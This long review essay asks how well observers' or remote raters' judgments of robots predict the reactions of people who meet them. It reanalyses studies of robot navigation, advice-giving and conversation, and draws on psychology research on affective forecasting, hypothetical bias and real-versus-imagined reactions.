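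Agrawal and colleagues warn in their abstract that paths people rate as sociable from overhead may disturb them at close range. This slightly overstates their data. Mean sociability scores from overhead were just under 4, the middle of the scale, so people had not rated the paths as especially sociable. Sociability scores were also not significantly lower from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint than from overhead. The researchers conclude that overhead sociability ratings are not valid for first-person settings, but their evidence is a difference in disturbance.

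Still, averaging partly explains why sociability did not differ significantly. For the two versions without a nod, the nearest pedestrian's scores were 0.75 and 0.49 points lower than the overhead scores. With the nod, they were 0.49 points higher, so the average gap across all three versions was only 0.25 points. The overhead view may well have made the robot seem more sociable when it did not nod, but the researchers don't report a test of those two versions alone.

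The early lane change scored higher on sociability and lower on disturbance than the other plain path from all three positions. But its advantage in sociability was 0.35 points from the nearest pedestrian's position and only 0.09 from overhead, and a designer could easily dismiss the smaller gap as noise.

### A nod seen from the ceiling

Overhead ratings of the nod could have misled a designer more seriously. To nod, the robot tipped its head by 45 degrees about 2.5 metres from the participant's position and slowed to 60% of its normal speed until its head came back up. Mean sociability from overhead was 3.99 with or without the nod. With the nod, it rose from 3.50 to 4.48 from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint and from 4.00 to 4.71 from the farthest's. A designer who relied on the overhead ratings would have seen no benefit from the nod and might have built a cheaper robot with a fixed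 head.

The obvious explanation is that the robot nodded at the participant. It can't acknowledge someone watching from the ceiling, who is not in the scene, and a head tipping forward is hard to see from directly above. But the slowdown makes the result harder to interpret, because pedestrians may have liked that the robot slowed down as it approached them. Overhead viewers could also see it slow down and did not rate it as more sociable, but they were not in its way, so they had less reason to appreciate it.

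The statistical evidence for the nod is modest. The *p*-values were 0.023 for the nearest pedestrian and 0.047 for the farthest, uncorrected for the six tests that the researchers ran on specific pairs of versions. The correction they used for the viewpoint comparisons would keep both values just under 0.05 if applied to only the three sociability tests, but would raise both above 0.05 if applied to all six. For the nearest pedestrian, the test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.8 points, so the benefit could be trivial or very large.

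Agrawal and colleagues also don't report a test of whether the nod helped more from one viewpoint than from another. If its effect varied as much between people from overhead as it did from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint, the true overhead effect could be anything from about −0.8 to 0.8 points. The overhead ratings are therefore weak evidence that the nod has no effect from above, but a designer with only those ratings would have had no reason to add it.

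Ratings of how disturbing the robot seemed complicate the case for nodding. With the nod, the mean rose from 2.51 to 2.91 for the nearest pedestrian and from 1.92 to 2.47 for the farthest, but fell from 2.31 to 2.07 from overhead. Neither rise was significant (*p* = 0.41 and 0.12), so both may be due to chance. If they are real, pedestrians found the nodding robot both friendlier and more disturbing, and a designer relying on overhead ratings would have missed both effects.

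### Near and far pedestrians

The farthest pedestrian's ratings were much closer to the overhead ratings than to the nearest pedestrian's. For the two plain paths, the farthest pedestrian's sociability ratings were within 0.1 points of the overhead ones. Averaged over all three versions, disturbance was 2.23 for the farthest pedestrian and 2.26 from overhead. The farthest pedestrian also saw the robot at eye level, but from more than twice as far away as the nearest one. Although the sample is small, this suggests that seeing the robot at eye level was not enough to make it disturbing.

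Affected people therefore don't share a single viewpoint that observers could try to match. The same 24 people gave the near and far ratings, so the difference came from where they were in the scene, not their tastes. If a developer averaged survey answers from everyone on a busy pavement, most would come from people the robot never came near. The average could look as reassuring as an overhead rating even if the robot bothered everyone it brushed past.

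People's attitudes to robots also matter. Participants filled in a questionnaire about these attitudes before the experiment, and those who felt more negative about interacting with robots later gave lower sociability ratings (*r* = −0.62), which accounts for 39% of the variation in sociability ratings between people. Disturbance ratings barely correlated with the same attitudes (*r* = 0.09), and Agrawal and colleagues infer that disturbance depends on what the robot does and not on who is judging. That may be true, but with so few participants the real correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5.

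### Watching an encounter or being in it

Chan, Hauser and Modak (2025), in *Shaping Perceptions of Robots With Video Vantages*, made a similar comparison with videos of robots that drove along hallways and used gaze cues. They showed the encounters from an "Observer" view and from the view of the "Encounterer", the person who meets the robot. Viewers consistently rated the robots as more socially intelligent from the Observer view.

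This fits the ratings of the two plain paths in virtual reality, where the robot also seemed more sociable from outside the encounter than from the nearest pedestrian's position, possibly because an observer can see both sides of the exchange. If a robot looks at someone and she steps aside, the observer may think the robot communicated well, while she sees only a machine turning towards her. The nod had the opposite effect, perhaps because Agrawal and colleagues asked about warmth and friendliness. People may need a robot to respond to them before it seems warm, even though it can seem clever when it responds to someone else.

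If the Observer view in Chan and colleagues' study raises all robots' scores about equally, it would not affect a choice between two gaze cues. But comparing scores from two studies that filmed their robots from different positions would still be misleading.

Neither experiment put anyone in front of a real robot. Agrawal and colleagues expect that a real one would provoke stronger reactions because of its noise, physical presence and the risk of being hit. They used virtual reality partly to exclude these influences, so that only the viewpoint would vary. This suited their question, but it means that the half-point difference in disturbance does not measure the whole gap between a remote rater and a pedestrian. The robot also followed fixed paths, so participants could not change its course.

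First-person video is not necessarily the best substitute for an encounter, either. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people judged robot paths and ranked first-person video as less useful than both virtual reality and overhead video. The *Vid2Real HRI* study offers some evidence in favour of first-person video. Its online viewers watched a four-legged robot wait at a door, filmed as an approaching pedestrian would see it, in four versions that differed in how the robot asked for help. The researchers then repeated two of the versions with a real robot and 26 people, and the results supported the online findings. But all the online clips were first-person, so it is unclear whether clips filmed from the side or from above would have done just as well.

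## Watching a robot help someone else and being helped by it

Someone watching a clip filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint isn't trying to get through the door and can't make the robot wait by stopping. To learn whether that matters, researchers have to compare people who watch an encounter with people who take part in it. Some of the most useful evidence concerns robots that give instructions, because only the person being instructed has to respond.

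### Polite advice about cupcakes

Giving advice can be awkward because it implies that the listener doesn't know what they are doing. People soften it with hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think", and with discourse markers, words like "well" and "you know" that add almost no meaning. In *How a robot should give advice*, Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013) tested whether robots should talk this way too.

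*Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers* (Steele, 2014) describes how the researchers filmed novice bakers making cupcakes while an actor gave scripted instructions, either plainly or with hedges, discourse markers or both. They then copied each video, replacing the actor with a robot but keeping the soundtrack, so the robot and the human said the same words in the same voice. Observers watched the videos and rated the helpers.

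Helpers who used hedges or discourse markers came across as more considerate, more likeable and less controlling, whether they were human or robot. Discourse markers improved impressions of the robot even more than of the human. The researchers suggested that people are surprised to hear a robot talk informally and so react more strongly. Using hedges and discourse markers together was no better than using either alone.

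Torrey and colleagues concluded that robotic assistants could benefit from speaking the way people do when they help each other. But an assistant's politeness is meant for the person it is helping, which in these videos was the baker. The bakers never met a robot, so they couldn't have rated one.

### Drawing a koala

Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014, *Let Me Tell You!*) gave similar advice to people who had to act on it. They divided 45 students and staff at Tufts University into three groups of 15. One group, the observers, watched videos of about two and a half minutes each, in which a robot told an actor how to draw simple things such as a tulip or a koala. The other two groups did the drawings themselves, one with the robot in the room and the other with it remotely, on a screen. Participants could say they were ready or ask the robot to repeat something, and a hidden researcher listened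 and triggered the robot's appropriate line.

Everyone saw four drawing tasks, two with a human-like robot called the MDS and two with a more mechanical one called the PR2. The robots spoke either directly or politely. In one step of a koala drawing, the direct version described an oval between the eyes and snout, then added "This is the nose." The polite version began "Great! Now, to add a nose, let's sketch" and described the same oval.

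At the end, people said which style they would prefer in future. Of the 15 observers, 12 preferred polite speech. In each of the two groups that did the drawings, 9 of 15 preferred direct speech.

The observers' stronger preference for politeness can't be due to the screen alone, because the remote participants also saw the robot on a screen and divided exactly as the people in the room did. Without the remote participants, the medium could have explained the difference, since the observers saw the robot on a screen and the people in the room met it.

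The difference could still be partly due to viewpoint. The observers watched the robot talk to somebody else, while the remote participants had it talking to them. *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* suggests that viewpoint may matter even when people only watch someone being helped. In that 2022 experiment, 128 people watched a video of one character helping another, from either the helper's or the receiver's position, and later divided money with a robot. Those who had watched from the receiver's position gave the robot more (*p* = 0.029).

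Strait and colleagues left out a fourth group, observers sitting in the room with the robot and the actor, because the actor could not behave identically every time. That group would have shown whether the medium affects people who only watch.

Physical presence may also have affected which of two robots people preferred. Of the 15 people in the room with the robots, 10 preferred the PR2 to the MDS, which people found eerier. In each of the groups that used a screen, 7 of 15 preferred the PR2. The researchers suggest that an eerie robot is easier to tolerate on video, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.34).

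### How much 45 people can show

The evidence for a difference in preferred speech is somewhat stronger than that. Assuming that everyone chose one style or the other, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.014 for the observers against all 30 participants and *p* = 0.06 for the observers against either group of participants alone. Combining the two groups is reasonable because their answers were the same, but combining groups after seeing that they match tends to make the *p*-value too small.

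The preference for direct speech is weaker still. The 95% confidence interval for the share of observers who prefer politeness runs from 52% to 96%, so most similar observers probably do. Among participants, 18 out of 30 preferred direct speech, with an interval from 41% to 77%, so similar participants may slightly prefer directness, slightly prefer politeness or be evenly split. Strait and colleagues write that preferences "seem to reverse" for people who take part, but it is safer to conclude that the observers' clear preference did not carry over. A designer relying only on the observers' answers would have overestimated how much users wanted a polite robot, but the participants' answers wouldn't have justified building a blunt one.

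In ratings given after each drawing, averaged over all three groups, people found the robot more likeable (*p* = 0.006) and less controlling (*p* = 0.001) when it spoke politely. The researchers report no sign that either effect depended on whether people watched or took part. Only the effect on considerateness did, with observers rating the polite robot as more considerate than the direct one and participants rating the two about the same (*p* = 0.014 for the difference between groups). This was one of many possible results, because the five-factor analysis has 31 main effects and interactions for each rating, but it was also the result the researchers had set out to look for.

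So participants, on average, seem to have liked the polite robot more but still not chosen it. Strait and colleagues think efficiency matters more to someone trying to finish a drawing. That makes sense in general, but the polite instructions for the koala's nose are only three words longer than the direct ones (22 against 19), and they start with the purpose of the oval, which might help.

The robot's praise could be another reason. The robot moved on when people said they had finished, regardless of how their drawing looked. "Great!" may sound encouraging to an observer, but someone whose koala came out lopsided knows that the robot would have said it to anyone who finished.

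The praise is also a difference from the cupcake study. The polite robot's script used several strategies, including compliments, reasons and saying "let's", and its voice came from a computer instead of an actor. The observers still reacted much as those in the cupcake study had, so a poor imitation of the original advice is less likely to explain the participants' indifference.

Strait, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) addressed a different weakness, the reliance on university students, in a follow-up titled *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive Perceptions of Language-Based Human-Robot Interaction*. They recruited a broader range of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and found that politeness still improved impressions of the robot. But they did not compare watching with taking part, so their result doesn't make the difference between the two groups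 at Tufts any more certain.

### An outgoing robot and a reserved one

Another experiment compared the two roles by varying a robot's personality instead of its manners. In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions from Inside and Outside*, Yanai, Murata and colleagues (2018) had 24 people each hold two short conversations with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the reserved version, Pepper asked how they had slept, offered to check their complexion and told them they looked well. In the outgoing version, it told them that other people liked their smile, then asked them to smile for a "smile check". The researchers filmed all 48 conversations and showed the videos to 15 other people.

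Participants thought the conversation went more smoothly with the reserved Pepper (*p* = 0.012), reported more eye contact with it (*p* = 0.018), and were somewhat more satisfied with it (*p* = 0.076). Observers, by contrast, were more eager to join conversations with the outgoing Pepper (*p* = 0.022) and thought that people seemed more satisfied with it (*p* = 0.079).

Neither difference in satisfaction is significant by itself, but they point in opposite directions. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent gives a *p*-value of roughly 0.01 for the contrast between them. This looks more like a rank reversal than the Tufts result does, though satisfaction was only one of several things the researchers asked both groups about.

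The reversal may not come from role, however, because the two groups also differed in age and gender. The 24 participants were between 28 and 50, and 21 were men. The 15 observers were between 18 and 24, and nine were women. Younger people might prefer a livelier robot. Role could still matter, because a participant has to smile on command for a machine, with a camera running, while an observer only has to watch.

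Yanai and colleagues also checked whether observers could tell which participants were satisfied. The observers' average judgment had a reliability of 0.89, where 1 is perfect consistency. Averaging 15 people's answers removes much of their disagreement, so this figure requires a correlation of only about 0.35 between any two observers. But the average judgment correlated at just 0.39 with participants' own satisfaction for the outgoing robot and 0.12 for the reserved one, so a developer who checked only whether raters agreed would have missed how poorly they judged satisfaction.

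Some of that mismatch probably comes from the participants' ratings. Each participant rated only two conversations, so one person's 5 could mean the same as another's 6, while each observer rated all the clips on one personal scale. The two groups' reports of eye contact also correlated weakly (0.13 and 0.28), even though observers can see eye contact. With only 24 participants, all these correlations are imprecise. The true value of the 0.39 correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

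The observers may have been judging how lively the participant looked. They gave higher marks to conversations in which the participant had found Pepper more outgoing, with correlations of about 0.7 for both versions of the robot. Those participants also looked more extroverted to the observers. This would explain how observers could agree on what a good conversation looked like without knowing how the participant felt.

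One of Yanai and colleagues' aims was for robots in offices and schools to draw onlookers into a conversation. Observers were the right people to ask about this, because only an onlooker can say whether she wants to join. Their answers are a poor guide to whether the person already talking to the robot is enjoying it. *M2HRI* also tested robot personalities on observers, so its results cover only people who are watching. It used a separate group of 15 for each of five conditions, and about 72% of the observers rated their experience with robots as 1 or 2 out of 5.

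### Following a robot round a laboratory

In both conversation experiments, observers and participants differed in more than their role. Tsoi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of role in the half of their 2024 study that used a simulated robot. In the other half, some people walked around with a real robot and others watched footage from cameras on the walkers' chests. In the simulation, 40 people steered an avatar through a copy of the laboratory, and another 40 watched recordings of those sessions from the avatar's position. Each viewer was matched with one participant's session, so the viewers saw the same variety of encounters as the participants.

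Everyone judged the robot on two tasks. In the first, the participant followed it around some large blocks. In the second, the researchers said that thieves had replaced some of the laboratory's art with fakes. The robot led the participant to a picture, asked them to count some object in it, and drove away to wait. When the participant moved away from the picture, the robot started to come back. The robot and the participant did this for four pictures.

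In the task of following a robot, people who watched the real robot rated it as more competent (5.05 on a seven-point scale) than people who followed it did (4.65, *p* = 0.05). In the art task, the difference was reversed. The table shows the average competence ratings for the art task. The paper gives the averages for both robots combined and for two of the groups. The other two were calculated from these, since all the groups were the same size.

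| Art task | Took part | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 5.59 | 5.29 |
| Simulated robot | 5.53 | 5.11 |
| Both combined | 5.56 | 5.20 |

Taking part raised the combined rating significantly (*p* = 0.022). With the real robot, recruitment might explain some of the difference, because only the walkers were local. With the simulated robot, both groups came from the same website and saw the robot on a screen from the same viewpoint. The difference there was 0.42 points, slightly larger than with the real robot, but it falls just short of significance on its own (95% confidence interval roughly −0.01 to 0.85).

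Tsoi and colleagues also dropped 35 participants because their recordings or surveys were incomplete. If trouble with the robot made incomplete records more likely, the remaining ratings would be too favorable.

The paper describes these differences as small or very small, but the effect sizes it reports for competence seem to be about half what they should be. For two groups of equal size, the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is about 2√(*F*/*df*), where *F* is the test statistic and *df* its degrees of freedom. For the art task, *F* = 5.39 and *df* = 156, which gives 0.37, while the paper reports 0.18. The published averages and standard errors also give about 0.37. For the following task, the effect size should be 0.44 instead of 0.22. Role therefore made a modest but not negligible difference.

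In the art task, viewers who watched the real robot rated it as less competent than participants did, but also as causing less discomfort (1.71 against 2.06, *p* = 0.06). Both discomfort ratings are near the bottom of the scale, and the difference may be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Approach to Deploy Interactive Robotic Simulators on the Web*, Tsoi, Hussein and colleagues (2020) compared people who interacted with a simulated robot called Kuri with people who watched videos of the simulation. The viewers rated the robot as more competent. The later paper calls its art result surprising in comparison, and suggests that the new robot, the more cluttered room or the more complex task might explain it.

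The task seems the most likely explanation, because people only followed the robot in the earlier experiment, and viewers of the real robot in the later study also gave higher ratings for following. The match isn't exact, though, because the later study found no significant difference between watching and following when it combined real and simulated robots.

If the gap changes direction with the task, a developer can't correct remote ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. Both groups rated the robot higher in the art task than in the following task, by 0.94 points among people who met the real robot and 0.24 points among viewers. A reward model trained on the viewers' scores would therefore learn a much smaller difference between the tasks. Neither experiment compared different ways for the robot to do the same task, so they can't show whether viewers would have chosen the wrong one.

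### What taking part adds

Participants, unlike observers, have a task to finish. Someone drawing a koala can judge an instruction by whether it helped her place the nose. An observer can judge only how the instruction sounded, so it isn't surprising that tone mattered more to observers at Tufts. In the task where people followed a robot, a robot that hesitates at a corner delays the follower but not the viewer. This might explain why viewers thought it more competent, although the researchers did not test that.

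Participants can also influence the robot. In the art task, someone who walked away from a picture could see the robot respond by coming back. A viewer saw the same movements but hadn't decided when to leave, so the robot's timing may have seemed less impressive. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) avoided this problem by not using videos for situations that normally require interaction. This limit is sensible, but it excludes much of what people want robots to do.

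The effect of attention is harder to assess. Someone who is drawing or counting has less attention for a robot's manners and may miss a difference that is obvious to an observer. If so, some participants at Tufts might have picked a style almost at random, which would also produce a nearly even split. Asking them again a few days later could have distinguished this from a real division in taste, because people with settled preferences would mostly have repeated their answers. Either way, the result matters to designers, since real users will be busy too.

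But taking part does not always feel like more work than watching. People who walked around with the real robot rated their effort at 1.98 out of 7, while those who watched the footage rated theirs at 3.05. The viewers also had to record answers about the pictures and follow events through a camera strapped to someone else's chest, so they were not necessarily free to concentrate on the robot.

One response is to ask observers to estimate the participant's opinion instead of giving their own. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), 80 online raters, recruited in two phases of 40, watched top-down clips of a person following a robot and scored how competent they believed the follower had found the robot. Half the clips showed the robot's original behavior and half showed an altered version.

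This at least points raters to the right person, and an altered version may have no follower to ask. However, Pepper's observers were also guessing how satisfied someone else was, and their guesses were not very accurate. These errors matter little if they raise or lower every score equally. But errors that depend on what the robot does could change which version looks better, and results from the following task and the art task suggest that this happens.

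## Predicting one's own reaction and having it

An observer who is asked "Would you be comfortable if this robot passed you?" has to predict his reaction to something that hasn't happened to him. Respondents to Zeng and colleagues' survey about cleaning robots had to make a similar prediction. Psychologists have often compared people's predictions of their own reactions with their real ones. Most of these studies are about encounters with other people, so they are better evidence of how predictions fail than of how often they fail with robots.

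### Feelings, urges and choices

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the prediction of one's own emotions affective forecasting. People are usually right about whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Do We Know What We Enjoy*, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Psychologists call this tendency the impact bias.

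In an experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious* (2022), 42 people predicted how happy they would be if someone accepted an offer they had made. Their predictions averaged 7.05, and the happiness they later reported averaged 6.35. For a bad outcome, they predicted 6.29 and reported 5.78 on average. In a second experiment with 96 people, the gaps were about the same size.

These forecasts were roughly a tenth too high. Someone who overestimated all his reactions to robots by a tenth would still rank the robots correctly, but overestimating some reactions more than others could change the order. One explanation for the impact bias is that forecasters concentrate on the event and forget what else will be on their minds. Someone watching a clip of a near miss has nothing else to look at, while a pedestrian who is late for work may forget the near miss by the next corner. The viewer might therefore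 overestimate his reaction to a near miss more than his reaction to a small delay, but this is a guess about how the bias applies to robots.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the impact bias is real. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes Levine and colleagues' argument that much of it comes from the questionnaires. People asked how they will feel in general after an election may instead predict how they will feel about the result. When they are later asked how they feel in general, they may not be thinking about the election at all. Levine and colleagues argue that people can accurately predict their feelings about the event itself. Wilson and Gilbert dispute this. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) says it is too simple to claim that people generally overestimate their feelings, because some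 studies find accurate forecasts and others find underestimates.

George Loewenstein described a different error, the hot-cold empathy gap. As Colman, Gold and Pulford explain in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, people in a calm ("cold") state don't fully appreciate how an aroused ("hot") state such as fear or pain will change what they want and do. A remote rater may know that a robot's horn would startle him but not realise that he would then jump out of the robot's way. So he could overestimate how upset he would be and still underestimate how much being upset would change his behaviour.

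Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. They encountered it in surveys that ask how much people would pay for things with no market price, such as a cleaner lake. People often say they would pay more than they actually will, since saying so costs them nothing.

### Three questions in a job interview

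Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine interviewing for a research assistant job. In the imagined interview, a 32-year-old man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether it is important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they would react, not how they should.

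The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who applied, without telling them it was a study. For 25 of them, the male interviewer mixed the same three questions in with 13 ordinary ones. The other 25 got questions that an earlier group of women had rated as equally surprising but not harassing, such as "Do you have a best friend?" A hidden camera filmed the interviews.

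| Reaction to the harassing questions | Imagined (197 women) | Real (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Challenged the interviewer rudely | 12% | 0% |
| Simply answered | 32% | 52% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

With only 25 women, the true rate of refusal could be as high as 14%, which is still far below 68%. Some of the women asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, but most of those waited until the end, when he invited questions.

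The figures for emotions are less solid. Chance could easily explain the difference in anger, though not the difference in fear. But the gap in fear may be smaller than the table suggests, because the women who imagined the interview described their feelings in writing, while the real applicants rated a list of emotions that included fear. A list prompts people to report feelings they might not otherwise mention. Still, the applicants' fear wasn't just ordinary interview nerves, because they reported significantly more of it than the women who got the merely surprising questions. So the questions did frighten people, and hardly any of the women who imagined the interview had foreseen it.

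Fear may also explain why nobody refused. The more afraid an applicant was, the less likely she was to confront the interviewer (*r* = −0.40), which fits Loewenstein's account. But the applicants also wanted the job, so they had something to lose that the other women didn't. They were slightly older as well (22 on average, against 19), and women who answer a job advertisement may differ from those who fill in a questionnaire.

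Imagined reactions can still show what women want, even when the real reactions differ. The women who imagined the interview were badly wrong about what they would do, but right that the questions were unwelcome. The real applicants' answers don't show that they were happy to discuss their underwear. If the researchers had asked both groups which interview they would prefer, the groups might well have agreed.

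An observer who watched the footage without sound might have thought the interview was going well. Nearly all the applicants smiled during or just after the harassing questions, and their smiles that didn't reach the eyes lasted longer in total than the other group's (6.4 seconds against 4.8). Woodzicka and LaFrance interpret this kind of smile as appeasement.

### Hearing a racist remark

A 2009 study by Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues comes closer to comparing a remote rater with someone on the spot. Some people were present at a racist act against a Black person, while others read about it or watched it and predicted how they would react. According to York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think*, people predicted that they would be very upset and take action, but those who were present responded with indifference.

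The study could not test whether people would have challenged the speaker because, as National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out, the researchers never asked those in the room to do so. The Yale Daily News reported a kinder interpretation from the psychologists Smith and Mackie. People who read about or watched the incident may have thought of themselves as egalitarians, while those in the room may have thought of themselves as cooperative research participants. If so, people who were indifferent in the laboratory might not be indifferent elsewhere, such as on a bus.

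This explanation matters for robots because most people who meet one in a study are also trying to be good participants. They may tolerate behaviour that would irritate them on the way to work. If so, their ratings are too favourable, and the observer's prediction could be more accurate.

However, even the people in the room were only witnesses to a remark about someone else. The study shows that people mispredict how they will react as witnesses, but it did not test how well a witness can predict the reaction of the person insulted. *Confronting intergroup bias*, a later review by Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), covers both targets and witnesses of racism and sexism, and concludes that people often overestimate how much prejudice will affect them.

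### Money against somebody else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each, which they could spend over 20 rounds to protect a stranger from electric shocks. Spending £1 in a round cancelled the shock, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing meant the strongest shock. At the end, a random multiplier could turn whatever was left into as much as £200. Each person had met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. After each decision, they watched what looked like live video of the stranger's hand, but the stranger worked for the researchers, who had filmed the shocks earlier.

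When the money and shocks were real, people kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said they would keep only £1.53 on average. Of 88 others who had the task described to them, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less when the money and shocks were real than when they were hypothetical.

The two groups didn't get the same question, so hypothetical bias may not explain the whole gap between them. People who read the description were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money. The average and spread of their answers are exactly what you would get if 24 people gave up all of it and two kept all of it, so it seems nobody chose a compromise. People in the real version had 20 chances to compromise. Someone who would spend £8 to make the shocks milder might well tick "spend" if the only other option is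 to let a stranger suffer.

A follow-up supports this suspicion. FeldmanHall and colleagues wrote three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real task, and people kept more money at each step. In the closest version, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money (*p* = 0.91). Assuming their decisions varied as much as the real ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about £3.50 in either direction, compared with an original gap of £11.

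The researchers attributed the first result to the pull of "money on the table", but people also kept the money in the last version, where it was imaginary. The detail of the situation and the form of the question seem to have mattered more. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on imagined encounters. However, the imaginary version also had no victim, so people might have kept the money partly because it hurt nobody, and the two groups could have reached the same average for different reasons.

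The people deciding would not get the shocks themselves, either. They resemble the customer waiting for a robot to deliver her dinner. She may tell a survey that pedestrians should come first but feel differently when she is hungry.

### Mice, meals and volunteers

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a real version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. At Ghent University, 192 students came one at a time into a laboratory with a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the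 situation and said whether they would press the button.

Of those who read the description, 34% said they would not press the button to spare the five mice, while 16% of those who faced the cages did not press it (*p* = 0.017). So people were more willing to act than the imagined answers suggested. Most chose to press the button in both versions, though, so the questionnaire correctly identified the majority preference.

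Colman and colleagues doubt that students in the real version who had heard of Milgram's fake shocks would have believed these shocks were real. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, students gave an average of 55%. But only 12 had been completely certain, most felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

The same study is the source of a much-cited claim about individuals. Students had also answered ten standard dilemmas on paper. Their answers predicted what they said they would do about the mice, but did not significantly predict what they actually did. As with Tsoi and colleagues' simulations, this doesn't show that the two results differ. Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply, and added that the study had less than a 50%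 chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of this kind.

Later work has found that imagined answers carry some information. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether two volunteers or one other would get a real, painful shock. Their earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) asked 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier to decide which strangers would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had let more imaginary people die than necessary were more likely to let more strangers than necessary lose the bonus. The stakes were tiny, but the earlier answers still had some predictive value years later.

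There is also a limit to how well any answer could predict these choices. When the volunteers in the shock experiment faced a second round, about a third of the people deciding switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn reports that a person's first decision didn't help predict the second. If a real choice doesn't predict the next one, a hypothetical answer could hardly do better. The switching wasn't just noise, because the people who switched thought the situation had changed.

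The direction of the error also varies. Colman and colleagues describe their earlier experiment in which people could click a switch to save five Ugandan orphans from losing a meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead.

| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

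People acted more often than predicted with the mice and less often with the meals. Correcting the predictions in the second experiment based on the first would therefore have made them less accurate. Among the Chinese participants, a clear majority for acting in the predictions became an even split in the actual choices, so the gap might have changed that group's decision as well as the percentages.

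### Explaining behaviour

The gaps between imagining and doing do not mean that people inside and outside a situation see everything differently. For more than thirty years, social psychologists assumed that the two groups differ in how they explain behavior. In 1972 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by character. On this account, a pedestrian who jumps away from a robot would say that it came too close, while an observer would say that she is a nervous person. Textbooks called this actor-observer asymmetry robust and firmly established.

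In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of the actor–observer asymmetry. Malle, Knobe and Nelson report in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007) that the average difference was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method, and fell to zero after correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Psychologists had kept citing a handful of studies that found the asymmetry, while textbooks left out the many that found nothing or the opposite.

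The asymmetry appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones, so the two cancelled out in the average. It also appeared when the event was hypothetical, and it averaged 0.32 in the 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words. Malle and colleagues therefore ran six studies using free explanations, where the old hypothesis was most likely to find support, and found no evidence for it. They did find other differences, such as in how much people explain an action by the reasons the person had in mind and how much by the background to those reasons, like upbringing or culture.

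A pedestrian and a rater may then explain the pedestrian's jump in much the same way, even if they disagree about whether the robot should have come so close. Explaining an action is a different task from saying whether you would like to be on the receiving end of it, so the failure of Jones and Nisbett's hypothesis doesn't refute the harassment study. But because the hypothesis failed, a researcher who expects observers and affected people to differ on some question about a robot has to check that particular question.

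### What memory adds and loses

Asking people after the event avoids prediction, but the answers depend on memory. Woodzicka and LaFrance reviewed the problems with surveys that ask women to recall harassment. Severe incidents and dramatic responses are memorable, but people may forget a mild incident they brushed off. They may also remember doing what they only wished they had done. In a laboratory study by Swim and Hyers that the review describes, 45% of the women who thought of confronting a man about a sexist remark said nothing out loud. If some of them later remember speaking up, a survey will overcount confrontations.

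So a prediction and a memory can err in the same direction. Women who had been through such an interview years ago might give answers quite similar to those of the 197 who only imagined it, but the similarity would prove little if both groups were describing how they would like to have behaved. The applicants filled in their questionnaire straight after the interview, so they had less time to misremember their reactions. Residents whom a city surveys about delivery robots once a year have much more time to do so.

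### From people to robots

None of these experiments involved robots, so applying them to robots means guessing which parts of an encounter people would fail to imagine. The best candidates are fear, social pressure and having something to lose. A machine that comes up fast from behind might frighten a pedestrian in a way that someone imagining it at a desk would not foresee. Someone watching the robot coach that urged people to keep practising might be sure he would walk out the second time it urged him to continue. Before Milgram's obedience experiments, people similarly predicted that most participants would refuse to keep giving shocks, but most continued.

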